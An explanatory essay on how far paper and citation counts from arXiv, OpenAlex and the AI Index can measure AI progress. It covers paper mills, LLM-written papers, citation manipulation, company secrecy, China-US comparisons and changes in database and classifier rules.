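# Can publication and citation counts still track AI progress?

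## Why forecasters count papers and citations

Bibliometric indicators are figures computed from publication records. The simplest is a paper count, the number of papers published on a subject in a given period. A citation count is the number of times later papers cite a particular paper or set of papers. Librarians and scholars have used such figures since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to search the literature or assess research. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) also use them as signs of how fast the field is moving. These forecasters usually care about AI progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do. A paper count measures how much research people write up, so it helps forecasters only to the extent that this amount tracks AI progress.

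### How a paper becomes a record

A publication record is a database entry that describes one paper. It typically lists the title, the authors and their institutions, the date, the journal or conference, the abstract and the references. Most records also include a DOI, a permanent code that a registration agency issues for a document. Anyone who counts AI papers by the hundred thousand relies on these records alone and does not read the papers.

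An AI paper usually first appears as a preprint, which its authors post publicly before peer review or without it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, the largest preprint server. The authors then submit the work to a conference or journal, where other researchers review it and editors or organisers accept or reject it. An accepted paper is published again, often months later, with revised text and sometimes a new title. Some preprints never appear at a conference or in a journal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the delay may make its split between preprint servers, journals and conferences inaccurate for the latest year.

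Databases collect these records from many sources. OpenAlex, the open database behind the AI Index's publication figures, draws on Crossref (an agency that registers DOIs), arXiv, the medical database PubMed and many other repositories. When a new record arrives, the software first checks whether OpenAlex already holds the work. A preprint and its journal version may have separate DOIs, and OpenAlex can attach both to a single work so that the paper counts once. The software then tries to match each item in the paper's reference list to a work, and records each match as a citation. A reference with no match normally isn't counted.

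### An example with three papers

Suppose a researcher has written three papers, and a database records nine citations to the first, three to the second and two to the third. The researcher's paper count is 3 and the citation count is 14. A top-cited list ranks papers by citations and keeps those above a cutoff. The AI Index ranks each year's AI papers this way and keeps the top hundred.

The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, as a single number for a scientist's whole record. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the remaining papers have no more than h each. The researcher above has an h-index of 2, because an index of 3 would require at least three citations for each of the three papers, and paper C has only two.

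| | Now | After one more citation to C |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to A | 9 | 9 |
| Citations to B | 3 | 3 |
| Citations to C | 2 | 3 |
| Paper count | 3 | 3 |
| Citation count | 14 | 15 |
| h-index | 2 | 3 |

One more citation to the paper with two raises the total by 7 percent and the h-index from 2 to 3. A matching error can also raise the h-index to 3, without any new research. If the database lists A's preprint and journal version as separate works and splits the nine citations five and four, the researcher now has four papers with 5, 4, 3 and 2 citations, which gives an h-index of 3.

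Hirsch proposed the h-index because he thought the alternatives were worse. A count of papers measures productivity but not importance, and one or two highly cited papers with many coauthors can dominate a count of citations. He also thought self-citation would inflate h less than the citation total, because most self-citations go to papers with far more or far fewer than h citations. But he pointed out in the same paper that a scientist trying to raise h would cite their own papers just below that threshold. A follow-up proposal, *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines*, still listed "hard to inflate" among the advantages of the h-index. That was a fair description for a senior physicist with an h of 40, as long as citations could not be bought.

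### What forecasters saw in the counts

A forecast is worth scoring only if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure. They were launching Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and their method began with a scenario some three to seven years away, such as a booming AI industry amid rising tension between the United States and China. They broke the scenario into the trends that would lead to it and looked for a published number to stand in for each trend. They projected that number forward from its past values, asked the crowd for a forecast, and treated a large difference between the two as a warning that something was changing. They gave the number of AI publications, a common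 metric for the quantity of AI research, as an example of such a number.

Forecasters need past data to project from, and publication records go back decades. The data are public, and anyone can count papers and citations from arXiv or OpenAlex at almost no cost. Forecasters can also apply the same counting rule to every country. The AI Index, for instance, counts a paper once for each country where its authors have an institution, so a paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution counts once for each country. Research budgets and head counts are harder to compare because governments and companies report them differently or don't publish them.

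Forecasters use counts mainly because they make it clear whose forecast was right. In June 2020 Foretell invited forecasts of the number of AI papers that would appear on arXiv from July through September. It defined an AI paper as any paper carrying at least one of five arXiv labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020). The quarter ended on September 30 and the organisers settled the question on October 1. If they had asked whether AI became more capable that summer, they would have needed a panel of judges. Some counting questions take longer to settle. Tamay (2019) posted a similar question about the calendar year 2019 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and it resolved only in March 2021.

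Stanford University's annual AI Index is the best-known user of these figures. It reports the number of AI papers published each year (about 258,000 for 2024), with the caveats that volume does not measure quality and that databases miss some research. National comparisons, most often between China and the United States, use each country's share of papers and citations. Metaculus, where members of the public submit forecasts, still has unresolved questions about such counts. One of them, Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020), covers 2021 through 2026 and is due to resolve on December 31, 2026. CSET transferred Foretell in January 2022 to INFER, a larger programme at the University of Maryland. In 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) under the research organisation RAND. That programme has since ended and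 is now a read-only archive.

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. One of the four categories consisted entirely of questions about how many papers in some branch of machine learning would appear on arXiv by a certain date. Prieto (2023) reviewed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* and was unsure how much such questions had to do with AI progress. Over six months or so, the number of new preprints may depend more on the conference calendar than on underlying growth.

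### Four distortions

That objection would hold if every paper were honest. Four further distortions arise from how papers, names and references get into the record.

- **AI-generated papers.** A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can produce prose and code, writes the whole paper or almost all of it.
- **Paper mills.** These are businesses that produce papers for sale, or sell places in the author lists of papers.
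- **Fabricated authorship.** A paper names as author a person who does not exist or who had no part in it.
- **Citation manipulation.** Someone arranges citations by payment, exchange or pressure, to raise a count.

A working group of two international mathematics bodies has collected examples of authorship and citation fraud. In *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues (2025) cite a German chemist who died in 2013 but was listed in 2020 as coauthor of a paper with nine colleagues from Pakistan. They also describe anonymous brokers who email researchers lists of papers to cite and offer a "thank you fee" for each citation. Some editors accept a paper only if its authors cite more articles from the same journal.

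The four do not all distort the same figures. An invented coauthor doesn't change the world total of papers but can add a paper to an institution's or a country's count. A purchased citation affects the h-index and the top-cited list but no paper count. Papers from mills and papers from LLMs raise the paper count, and their reference lists raise citation counts as well. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Opinion paper. Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, suggest that machine-written text may affect authors, words and references, which make up most of the data available for measuring science.

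People often blur two of these distinctions. The first is between AI-generated papers and AI-assisted ones, in which real researchers used an LLM for part of the work or the writing. AI assistance is not fraud. According to Agricola and colleagues, most editors and publishers accept it for copy-editing, usually without disclosure, and it particularly helps authors who are not native English speakers. Many publishers require a statement for heavier use, such as interpreting results. AI assistance may still raise the paper count if it lets a team write three papers in the time it once took to write two. The count would then need reinterpreting, but nobody would have cheated. An AI-generated paper need not be fraudulent either, since its authors may say openly how they made it and its result may be correct.

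People also confuse AI-generated papers with those from paper mills. A study of retracted neuroscience papers found a growing number from mills in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made LLM writing widely available. A mill can hire human writers, recycle old text, or sell authorship of a genuine manuscript. Only some mill papers are written by an LLM, so estimates of machine-written papers and mill papers overlap, and adding them counts some papers twice.

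Fabricated authorship can be hard to distinguish from real authorship. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) examined 17 million papers published since 2000 and found that author lists had grown longer across many fields. When they divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, output per author had fallen. They suspect "gift" authorship, in which colleagues who contributed little are added to a paper, though they acknowledge that large collaborations may require more effort per paper. Ordinary counting gives each listed author credit for a whole paper, and a gift author's h-index rises along with everyone else's.

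### Goodhart's law and the market for papers

Citation databases began as a search tool that let scholars who knew one important paper find the later papers that cited it. They were later used to judge people and institutions, which made them subject to Goodhart's law. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A paper count is informative about research while researchers write papers mainly because they have findings to report. Once a salary depends on the count, some researchers will look for easier ways to raise it.

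An extra paper benefits its author, the author's employer and the publisher, whatever it contains, at least until someone exposes its flaws. When Hirsch proposed the h-index, he suggested, with large error bars, that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and 18 for a full professorship, though he warned against relying on one number for such decisions. The Shanghai ranking of the world's universities takes into account how many indexed papers a university produces and how many of its staff are on the data company Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers. Many open-access journals charge authors a fee for each article, so they earn more when they accept more.

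Sellers have appeared because so many buyers stand to gain. Nick Wise, who investigates research fraud, has described Facebook and WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels where people trade authorship, citations and book chapters. LLMs have made plausible manuscripts very cheap to produce, and Agricola and colleagues expect paper mills to take advantage.

Mathematics shows where this can lead. Clarivate's 2019 list had 89 highly cited mathematicians. Eleven of them gave their main affiliation as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme, according to Agricola and colleagues. Only five of the 89 had won any of the major prizes that Edward Dunne, then executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, used for comparison. The prize figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prizes tend to go to work in number theory and algebraic geometry, while the people on the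 list worked mostly in areas such as differential equations and statistics. In November 2023 Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list because, it said, a field with few papers and citations is especially easy to manipulate. AI research is much bigger, so a few hundred purchased citations would barely change a national total, but they would noticeably change the count for a small subfield or one person's h-index.

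Publication and citation totals add up individual records, and many of those records belong to someone with a reason to inflate them, though hardly anyone fakes a paper to mislead an AI forecaster. How much this harms a forecast depends on whether the share of fakes changes over time. If fakes make up 5 percent of papers every year, they inflate the count but don't affect its growth rate. But if genuine papers rise from 100 to 110 while fakes rise from 5 to 20, the recorded count rises from 105 to 130, so growth of 10 percent looks like growth of about 24 percent.

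## What a paper count can say about AI progress

Even if every paper were genuine, a forecaster would have to decide what the count should stand for. It could stand for research effort (the time, money and computing power researchers put into AI), new knowledge (what the field learns in a year), or capability (what AI systems can do). Forecasters of AI progress usually care about capability.

Effort, knowledge and capability can increase separately. If a hundred teams spend a year on an idea that fails, the field has put in a lot of effort and learned only that the idea doesn't work. A company that trains a much larger model with a known method may gain a lot of capability and discover little. A theorem about why neural networks learn may be important knowledge for years before anyone uses it to build a better system. A paper count tracks effort most closely, because honest researchers generally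 have to do some work before they can write a paper.

### A simple model of the count

A short formula separates the things that can move a paper count:

papers counted = (research effort × papers written per unit of effort × share of work published and indexed) + fake papers

Researcher-years are a convenient unit of effort. The number of papers per researcher-year depends on custom as well as productivity, since a team can publish one project as a single long paper or as three short ones. Honest AI-assisted and AI-generated papers raise this number because each takes less human effort. The share of work published and indexed falls when a company keeps its results secret or when a database misses a paper the company published. Fake papers are counted separately because they aren't based on any research.

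With invented numbers, the count can double while effort stays flat.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort (researcher-years) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers written per researcher-year | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Share published and indexed | 75% | 85% |
| Genuine papers counted | 7,500 | 13,600 |
| Fake papers | 500 | 2,400 |
| Papers counted | 8,000 | 16,000 |

Removing every fake paper would not fix this, because the genuine papers alone rise by 81 percent with no increase in research. The count can also stay flat while research grows. It stays at 8,000 if effort doubles to 20,000 researcher-years, each researcher-year still yields one paper, and the share published falls by half to 37.5 percent.

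A paper count depends on four unknowns, one of which is effort, so a forecaster who has only the count needs outside estimates of the other three to work out effort. Estimating how much knowledge that effort produced also requires an estimate of how much an average paper adds. Capability is harder still to estimate, because it also depends on computing power, data and engineering that may never appear in a paper.

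### Growth since 2013

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the AI Index chapter on papers and models, reports about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. The count covers English-language computer science papers that a software classifier labelled as AI. It grew by an average of 8.8 percent a year over the eleven years, but by only 6.3 percent in 2024.

The 6.3 percent growth in papers doesn't show that AI slowed down. If LLMs helped each researcher write 6.3 percent more papers and nothing else changed, research effort was flat. If the database had yet to record some of the year's papers, or companies were withholding more of their work, effort may have grown faster than the count. The growth rate is consistent with all of these explanations, and none of them shows how much AI systems improved that year.

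The choice of papers matters even more than the choice of year. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted papers at five leading AI conferences and found a tenfold rise, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The 2014 figure is a little low because IJCAI, one of the five, held no conference that year. So AI research grew two and a half times or ten times in roughly a decade, depending on which papers one counts. The AI Index total includes older topics such as evolutionary computation and knowledge-based systems, which probably explains part of the gap. The five conferences published fewer than 5 percent as many papers in 2024 as the AI Index counted, so most of the papers in its total appeared elsewhere.

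Coakley and colleagues also offer a rough way to estimate the growth of reliable knowledge from papers. They used LLMs to check 52,328 empirical papers for code and public data. An earlier study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both, and 5 of 15 that shared only data. Applying those rates to each year's papers, they estimate that 28 percent were reproducible in 2014 and 64 percent in 2024. By that estimate, the number of reproducible papers grew almost 24-fold, more than twice as fast as the total number of papers. But the estimate relies on 22 replication attempts, and it doesn't measure whether the reproducible results are important.

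### Field size and new knowledge

Beyond some point, more papers might slow a field down. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this happens in two ways. Readers who face too many papers use famous ones to make sense of the rest, so authors tie their work to papers everyone already knows. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention, and none has time to spread through the whole field.

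A study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects found that the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations as a field grows. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent. The ranking of top papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the fifty most-cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

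Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper scores above zero if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it builds on, as though it had replaced that work. They estimate from a fitted curve that 49 percent of papers score above zero in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 percent in a field that publishes 100,000. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in their data.

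The pattern is clearer than its cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the rival explanation that a young field tries many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, and that this success both fixes the list of famous papers and attracts new researchers. They still found a significant effect of field size after controlling for time, but they could not rule this explanation out. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), a commentary on the study, calls the overload hypothesis plausible.

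A blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), also finds the hypothesis plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. That exception covers much of AI. A researcher who hears of a better training method can try it within days, even if the paper describing it never becomes famous. The list of famous papers may even be stable because a method works so well that everyone builds on it, as AI researchers have done with the transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs. Chu and Evans measured citations, and a field can keep citing the same papers while its systems improve quickly.

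Their study is better evidence against assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to the number of papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work by Klinger, Frank and others who found AI research concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. If so, many of the extra papers overlap. *More papers, fewer breakthroughs*, a 2026 article, raises a similar worry about scientists in other fields who use AI. It describes a sharp rise in publications across almost all disciplines and asks whether easy publishing will draw researchers away from risky, long-term work.

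### Who writes the papers and who builds the models

Universities write most AI papers, but companies build most of the leading systems. Stanford HAI reports that 68.1 percent of 2024 papers with a known author affiliation came from academia and 11.5 percent from industry. To count systems, its AI Index uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies made 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025 (91.6 percent), and academia made one on its own.

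Academic institutions publish more papers than companies even in expensive research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies, although Google and Microsoft each have more than any single university. A sector's share of papers is evidently a poor guide to its share of leading models. The academic papers are still relevant, since companies can build on the ideas in them.

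Industry accounted for 17 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. Citation counts did not reflect this growth, even though they give more weight to influential work than paper counts do.

Citation lag might explain the fall, because papers from 2024 have had less time to collect citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list may still change. However, the list compares papers from the same year, so lag explains the fall only if company papers gain their citations later than university papers do. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) give some reason to expect the opposite. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, they found that company-funded papers at ten AI conferences cite more recent work than unfunded papers do, and are more likely to cite other company-funded papers. Citations between company papers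 should therefore arrive early, although the study's data end in 2022.

How the AI Index sorts papers by sector probably matters more. Google had authors on seven of the top hundred papers in 2024, but the Index credits only six of the hundred to industry, so the industry figure must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. A shift towards joint papers would lower that figure even if company researchers were as influential as before.

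Epoch AI's list of models is not fully independent of citation counts, because a model can qualify by being highly cited, as well as by advancing the state of the art or having historical significance. The list has 119 models from 2023 and 95 from 2025, though these totals may change as Epoch AI adds older models. A lower count would not mean that the best models had become less capable.

### What the leading laboratories keep to themselves

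Companies may also be publishing less of what they learn. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of company-funded papers at the ten conferences rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. They suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own channels. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one industry author has also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Neither decline proves that companies wrote fewer papers. For example, if the number of company papers rises by 20 percent while the total rises by 50 percent, their share falls from 11 percent to about 9 percent.

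*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found some evidence of a broad decline in the number of papers from 2023 to 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The broad decline is hard to blame on commercial secrecy because it was not confined to one company, and delays in recording papers could have caused some of it. The steeper fall at Google DeepMind is stronger evidence of secrecy.

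In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting that made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the same report described embargoes of up to six months, and that managers blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* had already described leading AI firms asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

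Delaying papers lowers the annual count only temporarily, but papers that a laboratory blocks never enter it. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 papers a year at a steady pace and starts holding each one for six months. It publishes 50 in the first year and 100 in every year after that, so a forecaster who extended the first year's drop into the future would be wrong.

Either change would barely affect the world total. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 1,095 papers in a little over five years, or about 210 a year. If all three had stopped publishing, the AI Index count of 258,000 would have fallen by less than 0.1 percent.

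These laboratories carry more weight in citation counts than in paper counts. OpenAI's 64 papers received 17,709 citations, slightly more than the 17,030 received by Carnegie Mellon University's 878 papers. But Strauss and colleagues had to gather OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers from the companies' websites, because OpenAlex omits work published only there and contained no Anthropic papers.

Some AI capabilities leave no public record in papers or products. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that employees at both companies feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Outside researchers can't fully fill this gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for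 independent reviews* (2026). Even when a model is released, other researchers may learn little about how to build one. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry withholding key information.

### China and the United States

China's lead over the United States depends heavily on what one counts.

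| Measure | China | United States | China divided by US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers in the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

China's advantage shrinks as the measure becomes more selective, and it disappears at the top hundred papers. This may mean that China does more AI research while the United States still does more of the research that leads to the best systems. But the paper shares are rough, because the database listed no country for 39 percent of the 2024 papers. Secrecy may also lower the American share, since several of the laboratories that publish little are American.

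Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in the downloadable chapter, but 59 and 35 on the chapter's web page, and doesn't explain the difference. The ratio is almost the same in both versions, so the comparison between the countries still holds, but anyone who quotes the totals should name the version. Both versions assign a model to a country according to where its authors work. Neither count measures how far apart the best American and Chinese models are, so a country could lead in the number of notable models without having the strongest one.

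### What the counts can track

Paper counts are better at measuring research effort. A new AI researcher usually has to publish to get a degree or a job, so the number of papers tends to rise when more people enter the field. Conference attendance provides a separate check. Stanford HAI recorded about 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025, including 26,000 at NeurIPS, the largest. Online attendance makes these figures imprecise, but producing more papers per person doesn't raise them. If papers and attendance rise together, more people have probably entered the field, but if only papers rise, another term in the formula is more likely the cause.

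Counts can also track shifts between topics. In the ratio of one topic's paper count to another's, anything that raises both counts by the same percentage cancels out. For example, if LLMs help every researcher write a fifth more papers, the counts for robotics and computer vision both rise by a fifth, and their ratio doesn't change. This works only if the distortions are similar in both topics. Generative AI is a difficult case, because company secrecy could lower its count while its popularity attracts fake papers that raise it.

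Forecasters should also check whether a topic percentage is a share of papers or of topic labels. Stanford HAI puts machine learning at 37 percent of AI research in 2024, but that is machine learning's share of all topic labels, and its classifier can give one paper several. About 196,000 of the 258,000 papers (76 percent) have the machine learning label, and about 34,000 (13 percent) have the generative AI label.

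China's rise shows that a paper count can be useful even when it measures capability poorly. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, a bibliometric study from 2021, found that China already published more AI papers than any other country but still trailed the United States and Britain in citations. It interpreted the growth in papers as a sign of increasing scientific capability, which was likely to supply Chinese government and industry with knowledge and trained people. By 2024 China had a larger share of AI citations than the United States, and its papers in the top hundred had risen from 33 in 2021 to 41. In 2025 it produced more notable models than any country except the United States. A forecaster could not have used the paper count to predict how good those models would be, but could have used it to see the research workforce growing several years earlier.

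## Choosing a database and allowing for changes in its rules

Paper counts track research effort better than capability, but two databases can give different counts for the same year. A forecaster has to choose a database, decide which of its papers are about AI, and check whether its rules changed during the period studied. A rule change can cause a structural break, a point where a data series shifts because people changed how they produce or record it, rather than because the thing it measures changed.

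### Five databases

The databases differ most in how much checking a paper goes through before it appears. Volunteer moderators at arXiv look at each submission before it goes public and can decline work that lacks originality or scholarly interest, but they don't peer-review it. OpenAlex imports records from its sources without judging individual papers. Scopus (owned by the publisher Elsevier) and Web of Science (owned by Clarivate) cover only journals, conference series and books that selectors have approved. Google Scholar's software searches the web for documents that look like academic papers.

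| Database | What it includes | Who checks | Usual delay | How a fake gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | Volunteer moderators | Days | It looks enough like research to pass a moderator |
| OpenAlex | Almost anything with a DOI or a repository record | Nobody judges single papers | Days to weeks | Any journal or repository that feeds OpenAlex publishes it |
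| Scopus | Approved journals, conferences and books | An expert board picks titles; journals review papers | Weeks to months after publication | An approved journal accepts it |
| Web of Science | Approved journals, conferences and books | Clarivate's editors pick titles; journals review papers | Weeks to months after publication | An approved journal accepts it |
| Google Scholar | Scholarly-looking documents found online | Nobody | Days to weeks | Someone puts a convincing PDF on a suitable website |

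Scopus and Web of Science select whole journals rather than individual papers. This keeps out many journals that will print anything for a fee, but if a paper mill gets its work into an approved journal, the database counts it the same as honest papers. When the database finds out and drops the journal, it stops counting the journal's new papers, including the honest ones. The count rises and then falls, though the amount of research may not have changed.

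A forecasting question that must be resolved within days needs arXiv. A comparison of countries needs one of the other databases, because arXiv's records rarely give authors' institutions in a usable form. Scopus and Web of Science suit a forecaster who worries more about fake papers than about delay, but their standard counts leave out preprints. That omission is large in AI, where about 62,500 of the 258,000 papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, or 24 percent, were in repositories such as arXiv. Google Scholar is good for finding papers but poor for counting them, since it shows only a rough number of results and doesn't offer its records for download.

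### What counts as an AI paper

The simplest definition uses arXiv's categories. Authors choose a primary category and can add others, called cross-lists. Moderators can change either. An arXiv page, *Article statistics for 2022*, lists 4,635 computer science papers for January 2022 and another 868 cross-listed from other fields. Including the cross-lists raises that month's count by 19 percent.

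Cross-lists cause more trouble when someone adds categories together. The physicist Contaldi (2026) counted 6,008 September 2026 papers in artificial intelligence (cs.AI), 5,730 in machine learning (cs.LG) and 2,880 in computation and language (cs.CL). One paper can be in all three categories, so the number of distinct papers could be anywhere from 6,008 to 14,618, the sum of the three counts. Foretell's question avoided the problem by counting each paper once, however many of the five AI labels it had.

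Authors can also change how they label their papers. Contaldi estimates that cs.AI grew by 47 percent a year between January 2022 and November 2025, while cs.LG, the machine learning category, grew by 18 percent. Some of the gap may come from authors now adding the cs.AI label to papers they would once have listed only under cs.LG.

Another method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network". It works in any database, but it misses papers that use other terms and picks up papers that mention AI only in passing. Vocabulary also changes. Few papers used "large language model" before 2020, so a list of terms from 2015 would miss many recent papers. Adding new terms fixes that, but the forecaster then has to search the earlier years again with the updated list.

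The AI Index uses a trained classifier, the CSO Classifier, to assign topics to each paper from its title and abstract. The classifier works from a structured list of about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks for exact matches, then uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that place related words close together) to find topics described in other words. Finally, it removes topics that don't fit and adds the broader areas that the remaining topics belong to. By this method, 40.9 percent of the computer science papers in OpenAlex for 2024 were about AI.

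A small change in the classifier can look like real growth. OpenAlex had roughly 373,000 computer science papers for 2024 that the classifier did not label as AI. If an update led it to label 2 percent of those as AI, the count would rise by about 7,500, half the growth that Stanford HAI reported for that year. Anyone who extends the series should therefore run the same version of the classifier on every year's papers.

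### Papers with no country

Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3 percent of the AI papers from 2024. It says the spike in this "unknown" share probably reflects changes in how complete the metadata is. OpenAlex takes an author's country from the institution named on the paper or infers it from the author's most recent publications. If neither source gives an institution, the country is unknown.

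The published national shares include these papers with no known country in the total. When more papers lose their country labels, the share of each affected country therefore falls, even if its researchers publish as much as before. Dividing each published share by the 60.75 percent of papers with a known country gives that country's share of those papers alone.

| | Published share, 2024 | Share of papers with a known country |
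|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The corrected shares are accurate only if the papers whose country is unknown come from the same mix of countries as the rest. They may not, for example if researchers in one country more often post preprints without stating their institutions.

Missing country labels could explain all of the recent decline in the US share of papers. The published share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, from about 10.3 percent. If about 14 percent of papers had no known country in 2023, the US share of papers with a known country was 12.0 percent in both years. The US share of citations fell only from 13.0 to 12.6 percent, which also suggests that the fall in papers is largely a recording error.

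China's lead is harder to dismiss. The United States would match China only if its share of the unknown papers were 27 percentage points higher than China's. That would be strange, so China probably did publish more.

### Submissions to arXiv since 2016

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported three September totals for arXiv. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gave the October total.

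| Month | Submissions, all fields | Growth since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% a year | about 7.5 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% a year | about 2.1 years |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 4.4% in a month | |

The doubling time is the number of years between two counts, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. From 2016 to 2024 the ratio is 2.084 and its logarithm is 0.734, so the doubling time is 8 × 0.693 / 0.734, or about 7.5 years. Comparing one September with another avoids most of the seasonal pattern. A single October figure isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

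Two more years at the earlier growth rate of 9.6 percent a year would have taken arXiv from 20,569 submissions to about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual figure was about 15,600 higher, or 63 percent above the trend. Contaldi fitted a model with seasonal effects to every month from January 2010 to November 2022 and found that September 2026 was ten standard deviations above the model's projection. Given the usual scatter in monthly counts, that is also roughly 63 percent above the projection.

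However, the size of the excess depends on the trend used. Contaldi found that arXiv's annual growth had already risen to about 16 percent after the turn of 2023. Projecting that rate forward from September 2024 gives a forecast of about 27,700 for September 2026 and an excess of about 12,700. Both estimates of the excess include more than fakes, since they also cover honest papers that researchers wrote faster with AI, papers by people new to arXiv, and any research boom that the old trend could not have predicted.

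These totals also cover submissions in every field. About half of the September papers had no computer science label, and 8,203 of those were in mathematics, up from 3,945 a year earlier. Using the September record as a sign of booming AI research would therefore mean counting many papers about geometry and number theory.

arXiv moderates submissions but doesn't peer-review them, so a submission isn't an accepted paper in the usual sense either. But the official submission counts seem to leave out papers that moderators rejected. On March 12, 2026, the arXiv page *Monthly Submissions* listed a total of 2,980,812. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had imported from elsewhere gives 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles available to readers. Contaldi found 39,267 posted papers for September 2026, 2.7 percent fewer than arXiv announced, and attributes such gaps to withdrawals and reclassification.

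Even the month assigned to a paper can depend on the source. According to the help page *Availability of submissions*, arXiv numbers a paper by the month of its announcement, which may be later than the month of submission. A paper submitted on the afternoon of Friday, October 30, 2026 would normally appear on Monday, November 2, and carry a November number. Moderation can delay it further. A forecasting question should specify whether papers are counted by submission date or announcement date.

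### The AI categories

The 2026 surge hardly shows in the main AI categories. Contaldi used each group's growth from January 2022 to November 2025 to project the next ten months, then compared the projection with the actual figures.

| Group | Growth per year, 2022–2025 | Gap from trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 47% | −5% |
| cs.LG | 18% | +6% |
| cs.CL | 44% | −21% |
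| All computer science | 24% | +6% |
| Papers with no computer science label | 8% | +17% |

The AI categories still grew quickly. January-to-September totals for cs.AI rose by 43 percent in 2026, only slightly more than the 41 percent rise in 2025. Growth in arXiv's overall total changed pace twice, in mid-2022 because of computer science and between December 2025 and February 2026 mostly because of other fields. A forecaster using the overall total to track AI research would have been roughly right about the direction in 2023 and badly misled in 2026.

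Estimates of growth in cs.AI conflict. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new limit, and the Chinese technology reporter 闻乐 (2026) both give arXiv's figure of more than sixfold growth from 2024 to 2026. Contaldi's two annual growth rates imply that the category only doubled. The figures may differ because arXiv counted each paper only under its primary category, while Contaldi included cross-lists. The lower figure is safer to use because anyone can repeat the queries behind it.
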